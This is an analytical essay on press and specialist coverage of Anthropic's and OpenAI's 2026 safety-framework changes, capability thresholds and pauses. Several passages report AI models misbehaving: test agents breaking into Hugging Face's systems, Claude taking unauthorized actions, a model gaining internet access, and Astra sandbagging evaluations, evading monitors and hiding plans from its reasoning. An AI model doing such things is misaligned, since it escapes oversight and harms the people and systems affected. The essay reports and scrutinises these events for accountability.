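Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 never mentions pausing or delaying. It explains why the policy separates company plans from industry recommendations, then describes the roadmaps and Risk Reports. The policy's changelog only links to this announcement, although Anthropic promises elsewhere in the policy to use the changelog to record differences between versions. A reporter who read only the announcement and the changelog would have missed the subject of most of the headlines. Anthropic is more open in the policy's introduction, where it admits that its old promise applied regardless of what other developers did and that it can no longer commit to this.

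Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME's Perrigo about the change, saying that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* reprints these remarks along with others by Kaplan and by Chris Painter of METR. The remarks also cover the promise to match careful competitors, the roadmaps and the Risk Reports. Painter worried that because the policy no longer has a fixed point at which Anthropic must stop, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

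Other outlets built on TIME's interview. Semafor, a news site, summarised the change in about 115 words. Frank Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, written for the technology site Futurism, is more than seven times as long and quotes the policy's introduction, but it covers no more of the provisions than Semafor does. Both articles report that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, without mentioning that it kept part of that promise.

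Bloomberg covered this point better. Newley Purnell's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* explained that Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Purnell attributed this to the company's blog post, but the condition appears only in the policy's appendix, so he had presumably read the policy or another report on it. His article spends one sentence on the condition and two paragraphs on a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms. The Star (2026), a Malaysian newspaper, ran Bloomberg's story on February 26 and added the companies' valuations in ringgit, so some readers abroad would have seen only that one sentence about the promises that remained.

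The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", according to Mowshowitz, who says the Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. It is unclear how much of the policy the article described.

### The Pentagon and other explanations

Several outlets connected the rewrite with Hegseth's ultimatum. The broadcaster Democracy Now! put both in one headline, *Anthropic Drops Safety Pledge as Hegseth Demands Pentagon Access to AI Models* (2026), and said the reversal "comes after" the ultimatum. Landymore wrote that the timing couldn't be overlooked and raised the possibility that Anthropic had capitulated. CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) also mentioned the dispute in its headline, but its reporters, Duffy and Eadicicco, cautioned that it wasn't clear whether the two events were related.

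CNN was right to be cautious. The Pentagon was objecting to Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which come from its rules for customers and not from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, said that staff had been able to read early discussion of a similar rewrite since January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated for at least three months. Mowshowitz also had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". So the dispute might have affected the publication date, but Anthropic had planned the rewrite long before it.

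In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: American politics had turned against regulation, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

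The news articles concentrated on competition and politics. Bloomberg, Semafor and Futurism omitted the problem with testing, though Painter raised it, saying that ways of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. The testing problem might have worried general readers more than the competition, because it means the company can no longer say clearly whether its product could help someone make a biological weapon.

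### Twelve provisions in five accounts

*The end of voluntary pauses* covered the rewrite in about 500 words at the top of Transformer's weekly briefing. Mowshowitz published a second essay two days after his first, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*. The table combines his two essays in one column and counts a provision even if a writer mentions it only briefly.

| Provision | Purnell (Bloomberg) | Semafor | Transformer | Mowshowitz | GovAI |
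|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General promise to pause removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Promise to match competitors' safeguards | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ASL-3 protections kept for chemical and biological weapons | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New sabotage threshold | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New threshold for automated research | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
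| Nuclear, radiological and cyber risks removed | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company plans separated from industry recommendations | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk Reports | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| External review in some cases | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Board and Trust approval in some cases | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The gap is large, but it doesn't consistently match the type of publication. Transformer, which has specialist readers, reported the same two provisions as Bloomberg. CNN reported at least one provision that Transformer left out, the separation of Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

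An outlet with a few hundred words would reasonably start with the promise to pause. But someone who read only Semafor or Futurism might think Anthropic had dropped its existing protections against bioweapons, when it had in fact promised to maintain them. They also would not know to look for a Risk Report a few months later.

Mowshowitz noted that, in the roadmap published with the policy, Anthropic said automated research could arrive as soon as early 2027. None of the articles from Bloomberg, Semafor, Futurism or Transformer mentioned this date. This omission is harder to explain, because the date takes no technical background to understand and suggests how soon the weaker promises might matter.

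### Had the old policy "categorically" barred anything?

Perrigo wrote in TIME that the earlier policy had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without appropriate safety measures. This overstated the policy, which since October 2024 had contained an exception for cases where competitors were less careful. As GovAI points out, that exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

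Perrigo could have fixed the sentence by adding one clause about competitors. But he had some excuse, because Anthropic had described its promise in much the same way, and the changelog of version 3.0 still includes Anthropic's 2024 claim to be maintaining that commitment. In GovAI's view, Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

The exception changes what Anthropic gave up. GovAI explains that the company used to start from a high level of safeguards and would lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic would previously have had to invoke an exception and acknowledge the danger to carry on, but it can now carry on by default and must stop only in special circumstances.

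Other short summaries also contained errors. Semafor wrote that Anthropic would have stopped training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, but the old policy never required certainty. GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment* said that the company had previously paused work on models it could classify as dangerous, when it had only promised to do so. According to Mowshowitz, the prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, which Oliver Habryka opened during the 2023 dispute, had fallen to about zero.

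CNN described the new framework as nonbinding, but Anthropic used that term for the roadmap's goals, not for the whole policy. Specialist publications could be just as imprecise. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Anthropic had removed its commitment "to never release catastrophically harmful AI", but the old policy allowed the company to release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards were good enough.

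Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, gave the simplest summary of Anthropic's old pledge, and one of the better ones, in a press interview that the institute excerpted as *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. She said that under the pledge, Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them. Her summary leaves out the exceptions, but it doesn't add a guarantee that Anthropic never gave.

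### Promises and revisions

Reporters also had to decide whether Anthropic had broken a promise or revised a document that it had always said it would revise. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that Anthropic had expected from the beginning to have to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 but was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks that companies know too little about future risks to choose binding commitments wisely, and that people were mistaken to treat the policy as a set of hard commitments.

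Karnofsky also argued that the old rules did some harm. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold brings expensive safeguards or a pause, staff have a reason to understate what the model can do. Transformer reported this argument, but Bloomberg, Semafor and Futurism did not.

Critics replied by citing what Anthropic's staff had said about the policy. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company "to a mast". Some said they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they failed. He also pointed to Evan Hubinger's 2023 defence of the policy, in which Hubinger accused a sceptic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he was explaining where the policy's lines were, not predicting that they would never move.

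Thomas thought this exchange was a poor example, but he largely conceded the wider point. He said the early text and many employees' statements had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those responsible. This is an unusually direct admission from someone at the company. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to change the policy, but its staff often spoke as though it wouldn't, as the critics say.

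Habryka called Anthropic's old rules "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon them, but he still wanted people to hold it responsible for having made the promise. Neither side was simply asking Anthropic to restore the rules, yet news articles usually presented a choice between keeping a pledge and dropping it, which left little room for his position. Bloomberg printed the spokeswoman's defence without the critics' evidence, and Semafor and Transformer also left out what employees had said.

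Mowshowitz was fairly generous about the mainstream coverage. He took the Journal's headline as typical and said it "oversimplifies the situation, leaving a lot out, but doesn't seem wrong". In his second essay, he also agreed with TIME's description of the change as dropping a flagship safety pledge. His judgement holds up for the headlines, but less well for sentences such as Perrigo's about the categorical bar, which left out an exception that was part of the old promise.

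### Who read version 3.0 most closely?

For Transformer, Shakeel Hashim interviewed Kaplan and identified him as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes Kaplan one of the two people who approve the Risk Reports and propose changes to the policy. Bloomberg didn't quote Kaplan, and Semafor called him only "one executive".

Anthropic repeatedly says that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and Hashim thought "will not" would be more accurate. Anthropic's best evidence for "cannot" is a RAND report that describes Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". The industry list, however, calls for roughly Level 4. That may well be too expensive for a company that wants to keep up with its competitors, but expense is a reason to choose not to do it, so Hashim's correction seems fair.

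He described the surviving promise less carefully, writing that Anthropic would hold itself to its *original* commitments if it had a substantial lead. Under the appendix, Anthropic would instead need a strong argument based on the new recommendations, which have no fixed lists of safeguards. Bloomberg's sentence about the lead is slightly closer to the text, although Purnell didn't mention that Anthropic also promises to delay when its competitors are more careful than it is.

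Mowshowitz covered every item in the table, but not until April 1 and 3, more than five weeks after the release. He opened the second essay by admitting, "Normally I would pay closer attention to the exact written contents". He explained that Anthropic could change any part of the policy, and that much of it depended on the company making a strong argument and judging that argument itself, so readers were really deciding whether to trust Anthropic.

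His reduced attention caused at least one error. He wrote that Anthropic would not let itself be delayed if it tried and failed to match competitors with strong safety measures. The appendix promises a delay in that case. Only the clause on copying individual safeguards allows Anthropic to go ahead. He described the two clauses more accurately later in the essay. He also wrote that security must now protect against insiders, but the demand that even malicious employees be unable to cause a catastrophe is on the industry list, in the row for automated research.

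In the same essay, Mowshowitz asked what Anthropic would do if it had no significant lead and its strongest competitor had worse safeguards. He thought this the most likely situation, but the appendix has no clause for it. Other parts of the policy would require Anthropic to compare itself with its competitors in a Risk Report and get the board and the Trust to approve it. Nothing would require Anthropic to wait, though, and he presumed that it would proceed.

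Mowshowitz also read the documents published alongside the policy, including the first Risk Report, a 104-page document in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model was "very low but not negligible". He agreed, but pointed out that the strongest arguments for this depended on what the model couldn't yet do, so they would weaken as models improved. He thought that the planned safeguards for automated research dealt mainly with misuse and existing bad behaviour, and that the central danger was AI systems improving too quickly for people to control.

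GovAI published the most systematic comparison with the earlier versions. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote about 3,500 words and thanked eight people for comments, which is more time and help than a reporter on deadline has. They noticed that Anthropic had dropped a promise when it introduced the merged research threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a similar argument, and only once a model is much more capable.

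GovAI's article says that Anthropic would adopt stronger safeguards if it had a clear lead, but omits its promise to delay its work in that case, which Bloomberg had reported. On March 17, Williams and Freund had to add information about the promise to match competitors, and they still described only the clause that doesn't require a delay.

Bloomberg, Transformer, Mowshowitz and GovAI all failed to report that both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. If Anthropic had a clear lead and a model that could help experts make a new kind of biological weapon but couldn't double the pace of AI research, neither promise would require a delay. Mowshowitz mentioned Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of its own contribution, a speed-up of about 9 percent, and suspected that the true figure was higher, but the threshold is 100 percent. Restricting the promises to highly capable models removes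 much of what remained of the pledge, and finding that restriction meant following a footnote in the appendix back to a definition three pages earlier.

| Account | Date in 2026 | Approximate words | Provisions reported, out of 12 | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | By February 25 | – | At least 4 | At least 3 |
| Semafor | February 25 | 115 | 1 | 1 |
| CNN | February 25 | – | At least 2 | At least 1 |
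| Purnell (Bloomberg) | By February 26 | 700 | 2 | 3 |
| Landymore (Futurism) | Late February | 850 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformer | February 27 | 500 | 2 | 3 |
| GovAI | By March 17 | 3,500 | 11, and 1 in part | 4 |
| Mowshowitz, first essay | April 1 | 7,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Mowshowitz, second essay | April 3 | 7,500 | 12 | 4 |

The depth scores make the shorter articles look more thorough than they are. Bloomberg's score of 3 depends on one paraphrased clause. The number of provisions an article mentions is a better measure of how much a reader would have learned, though it favors longer articles and gives the loss of the pause the same weight as a rule about external review.

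GovAI's analysis compared the old and new clauses most closely and came out at least two weeks before Mowshowitz's, which went further on what the new promises would mean in practice. On February 25, Bloomberg was a better source than Semafor or Futurism on whether Anthropic might still pause.

GovAI and Mowshowitz, who both read the rewrite closely, also disagreed about it. GovAI was rather negative at first but became more positive. It reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception while playing down the danger, or dropped it openly and published more information. GovAI preferred the last. Mowshowitz also welcomed the honesty, but thought that fear of breaking a promise had pushed Anthropic to prepare safeguards in time, and that public goals would push it less. GovAI partly agrees, since it doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable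 risk would cause as much alarm as an actual pause would have.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic published four more versions of the policy by August 2026. A May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for automated research. All four versions have a redline, so reporters could easily have found the altered wording.

It is unclear whether any news outlet, newsletter or research institute covered these revisions when they appeared. The analyses by GovAI and Mowshowitz are still useful for understanding how the policy works, but they give definitions of those two thresholds that Anthropic has since replaced.

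## How did the news report models that reached a threshold?

In 2026, OpenAI twice decided that a model had reached a cybersecurity threshold. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February and classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Technology desks and trade publications covered all three events. They usually named the threshold, but less often reported what OpenAI had promised to do when a model reached it.

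### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5. Altman posted that it was the company's first model to hit High for cybersecurity. In a more cautious formal statement, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but couldn't rule this out and would act as though it had. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2026) printed Altman's post and the company's explanation that it was taking a precautionary approach.

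Transformer's *Going in blind*, sent to subscribers the next day, led with the uncertainty. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 within an hour of OpenAI's model, and had resorted to surveying 16 employees to judge whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's work. Transformer argued that companies were losing the ability to tell whether their models were dangerous. It did not mention what OpenAI's framework required for a High model.

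The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, soon claimed that OpenAI had skipped one of the required safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the claim on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* and explained why it might matter in court. The California law SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

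The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the column on risks, OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber capability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get past the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. In the column on safeguards, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention autonomy.

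OpenAI told Fortune that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards, so a model rated High needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written, without that condition. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

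The text mostly favours the Midas Project, though OpenAI's reading has some support because the danger in the risk column does depend on autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists arguments it might use to show that it has guarded against a misaligned model, including that the model can't act autonomously. On that list, a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, not a reason to skip it, and OpenAI would set out the argument in a report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

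OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't tell whether the model was High for cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but relied on proxy tests and assumed the model lacked that capability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

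Nolan gave both readings and quoted the phrase OpenAI relied on, which is more than most news reports on frameworks have done. But she left out the words about large-scale internal deployment and wrote as though the safeguards were a condition of releasing the model. Readers therefore wouldn't have known to ask whether OpenAI was using the model on a large scale internally. OpenAI may well have been doing so, since it had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", a line Transformer had quoted. Fortune also revised the article on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to say that the company disputed the claim.

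Gallagher later presented the Midas Project's side at more length in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but according to Gallagher it concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher adds that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, both found the clause unambiguous.

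No authority seems to have ruled on it. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher says no independent body exists to settle such a question before a company releases a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California did sue OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents. It is unclear whether the suit covers GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan wrote that penalties could run into millions of dollars. Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, so a total that high would require several violations.

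### Had the Hugging Face models already reached Critical?

On July 25, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, Fortune quoted OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Four news articles had missed that clause in April 2025. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, also explained what Critical means for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

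Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, both thought that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold. Johnston also thought this could be disputed, because it is unclear whether the flaws the models used would count as "all severity levels". That doubt applies only to the framework's test about finding flaws. A model can also cross the threshold by meeting the test about attacks, which has no severity requirement. Nolan had paraphrased both tests correctly, but she let the doubt appear to apply to the whole threshold.

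OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report. It answered the question indirectly in August and September. One of the two models involved in the break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI said it had assessed as High. The other was a more capable, unreleased system. OpenAI later called Astra, which it said took no part in the break-in, the first model it had designated as Critical. So it had not designated the unreleased system as Critical, though it did not explain why in the posts announcing Astra's status.

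Johnston also returned to the February dispute. Even on OpenAI's reading, a High model needs the misalignment safeguards if it has long-range autonomy, and these models had reportedly worked by themselves for days. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had admitted it was not monitoring the model that got out. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The admission strengthens Johnston's case, because the framework lists oversight of a model's actions as one of the protections against misalignment. OpenAI could reply that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment, but that question is also unsettled.

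In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary and did not mention the state's law. The likely explanation is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to set out how it meets its obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had also written a separate document for California's law, SB 53, just before it took effect, and Gallagher argues that this document is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company can choose which of its promises the law covers, reporters have to check which document a broken promise came from.

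### Who explained what Critical meant?

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It gave both tests in full. It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and had begun monitoring the model for risky actions in every setting where the model could use tools.

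Some early reports got the announcement or the framework wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, but it listed harmful persuasion among the framework's categories, which OpenAI had dropped sixteen months earlier. In *AI #181*, subtitled "Astra Goes Cyber Critical", Mowshowitz wrote on August 13 that OpenAI had "classified" Astra as Critical, but OpenAI did not make that decision until September 1. In this case the technology desk was more exact than the specialist, since Axios correctly reported five days after his post that Astra *may* have reached the threshold.

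OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI also reprinted both tests for the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explained the threshold by quoting an OpenAI vice president, who said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a fair summary for a general reader, but it omits the test about new kinds of attack and the phrase about severity, which Fortune had shown to be open to dispute.

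Axios also wrote that this was "the first time any model has posed such a risk". OpenAI had claimed only that Astra was the first model it was designating at that level. The framework doesn't cover other companies' models, and the experts in Fortune's July article thought OpenAI's own models had reached that level before Astra. It is unclear how wire services and national newspapers explained the term.

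### Astra's safeguards against the framework's text

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's standard for release. It described protections against criminal use of the model and against the model acting without authorisation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems are supposed to catch requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first. Axios reported the restricted access and OpenAI's general account of the safeguards, but did not compare either with the framework.

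Such a comparison would have shown that OpenAI didn't meet one of its own expectations. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text again before any model reached Critical. When it named Astra as Critical, it had not published an update, and the framework link in *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 revision. OpenAI broke no rule, because it had not promised an update. But in the 2025 framework, it had left the Critical standard for safeguards to be written later. In its September posts, OpenAI described how it had protected Astra but did not say whether those measures amounted to the missing standard.

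OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, disclosed that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

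An entry in the 2025 framework says that if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards should still hold given that ability. OpenAI reported the weakness candidly and said it was investigating, but the overview doesn't mention the entry or explain how Astra satisfied it. OpenAI referred readers to a longer system card for more detail.

### Pauses that nobody measured against a promise

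According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new security requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it named Astra as Critical.

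Whether this satisfied the halt clause depends on when the clause began to apply. If it applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, the company could argue that its new requirements were already in place by then. The halt ends when OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is easier than proving that they work. But in February OpenAI had treated a model that might be High as though it were High. If it had treated a model that might be Critical the same way, it should have stopped all further development of Astra on August 7 until it had specified the safeguards. For models that are only forecast to reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development and does not mention a halt, so OpenAI had some basis for continuing.

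Axios reported the pauses on August 18 and again on September 1 but did not mention the halt clause, in which OpenAI had once promised to stop in circumstances much like these. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and did not mention the clause in any of its August and September posts on Astra and the pauses.

Anthropic announced pauses of its own at the end of August, after its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. About 150 product engineers moved to security and related teams. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the pause more broadly, as a pause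 in training unreleased models, and compared it with OpenAI's.

Neither article mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy. The February rewrite does not seem to have required the August pauses, so Anthropic apparently went beyond its framework. A sentence on whether the company was following a rule or improvising would have helped readers.

Adler came close to making the point in Nolan's article. He welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Safety frameworks were supposed to provide that predictability.

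The depth scale has no step for comparing a company's conduct with its framework, so the table records that separately.

| Article (2026) | Defines the threshold | Gives the safeguards or halt required | Compares conduct with the framework | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, February 6 | No | No | No | 2 |
| Nolan, February 10 | Loosely | Yes, without the internal-use condition | Yes | 3 |
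| Nolan, July 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Axios, August 18 | No | No | No | 2 |
| Axios, September 1 | In part | No | No | 2 |
| Axios, on Anthropic's pauses | No | No | No | – |
| Nolan, September 2 | No | No | No | – |

The same reporter wrote both articles that made the comparison, and both drew on Calvin and the Midas Project. When Nolan wrote about the pauses in September, she quoted Adler on what the companies should do next but did not mention either framework. Having a source with a complaint about a specific clause seems to have mattered more than the type of outlet.

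### Waiting for a new framework

On August 18, OpenAI also said that it would change the Preparedness Framework. In its post, the company promised to "evolve" the document and take an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. Axios, which had attended a briefing, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Constantin, citing Axios, wrote that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was admitting that its rulebook was outdated and "rewriting the whole thing". Officials may have used stronger words at the briefing than in the post, but what OpenAI published doesn't support eWeek's account.

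OpenAI replaced much of the framework in April 2025, including the definition of Critical that it applied to Astra, but Axios and Constantin both said that most of the framework dated from 2023. Astra might not have passed the broader 2023 test for finding flaws. Help Net Security's mistake about persuasion also fits the older document. The 2025 revision had received a fair amount of coverage, but sixteen months later these reporters seemed barely aware of it.

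Constantin also overstated one of OpenAI's figures. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the monitored activity. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which sounds like a fifth of all the computing OpenAI does.

It was also unclear who would apply the rules in the meantime. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) noted in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

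OpenAI published several related documents that autumn, and a reader could easily have mistaken one of them for the promised revision. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. In it, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. A month later, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* called the Model Spec "the revised framework", though it does not deal with capability thresholds.

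On November 18, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) how it now reviews models before each stage of training, internal use and release. It said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Chinese technology site IT之家 chose a different detail for its headline, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (roughly, "OpenAI reveals a loss-of-control scare"). It reported that after a model in training got limited internet access on September 20, OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

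OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, but by then it had begun to argue for thresholds shared across the industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarised a post in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before moving past each new level of capability. They suggested measuring those levels partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind their competitors. OpenAI had already made much the same promise unilaterally in 2025 about its own Critical models.

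## Did the coverage affect what officials noticed?

Coverage probably influenced which companies officials questioned, but there is little evidence that officials learned from it what the safety frameworks require. Officials who wrote to AI companies or sued them mostly cited broken promises or incidents, and it is unclear whether any of them relied on a capability threshold. The best-documented case is an August 2025 letter to Google, which 60 British lawmakers signed at the request of activists.

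An official document that cites an article is the strongest evidence that the article had an effect. An official repeating a detail that only one outlet had published is almost as strong. In May 2025, for example, Jared Kaplan spoke to TIME about how much Claude Opus 4 helped novices. A lawmaker who repeated his remarks soon afterwards would almost certainly have got them from TIME, directly or at second hand. A quotation from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would prove much less, because anyone can download the policy.

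Timing alone is weak evidence that coverage influenced an official. An official who writes to a company a week after a critical article may have read it, but the official and the reporter may also have responded to the same event or been briefed by the same advocate. The timing suggests influence only if the official had no likelier source for the concern.

Reporters can also draw an official's attention to something before they publish. When Fortune asked the California Attorney General's office about the claim that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex, the office learned of the claim if it hadn't already heard about it.

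### When news moves politicians

Political scientists have studied for decades whether politicians take their priorities from the news. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies, most of them American, of periods outside election campaigns. Almost half found that the news strongly affected what politicians paid attention to. Four found a considerable effect, three a weak one and four hardly any.

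Much of the disagreement came from how researchers measured political attention. All the researchers who found strong effects measured what Walgrave and Van Aelst call symbolic attention, such as a president's speeches and press briefings. Researchers who looked at legislation or budgets found much weaker effects. Hearings and open letters to AI companies are symbolic in this sense, whereas a law requiring companies to publish their frameworks is substantial. If the pattern holds for AI, coverage of frameworks should have affected letters and hearings more than laws.

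According to Walgrave and Van Aelst, news has more influence when politicians couldn't otherwise observe a problem, when the subject is new to them, and when one institution is clearly responsible for dealing with it. Negative stories also have more effect, as do stories that define a problem clearly and point to a solution.

Safety frameworks fit only part of this description. They were new, and few politicians could see for themselves how AI companies tested their models. But until laws such as California's SB 53 took effect, no public body was clearly responsible for a company's voluntary promises. An accurate article about a framework also needs many conditions and exceptions, such as when Anthropic would still delay a model, and these make it less likely to prompt a politician to act than a simple claim like "Anthropic drops its safety pledge".

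Walgrave and Van Aelst add that respected outlets have more influence than marginal ones, though that influence can be indirect. In one study they cite, The New York Times affected Congress only through ABC News. A newsletter might similarly have most of its effect when a larger outlet reports its findings.

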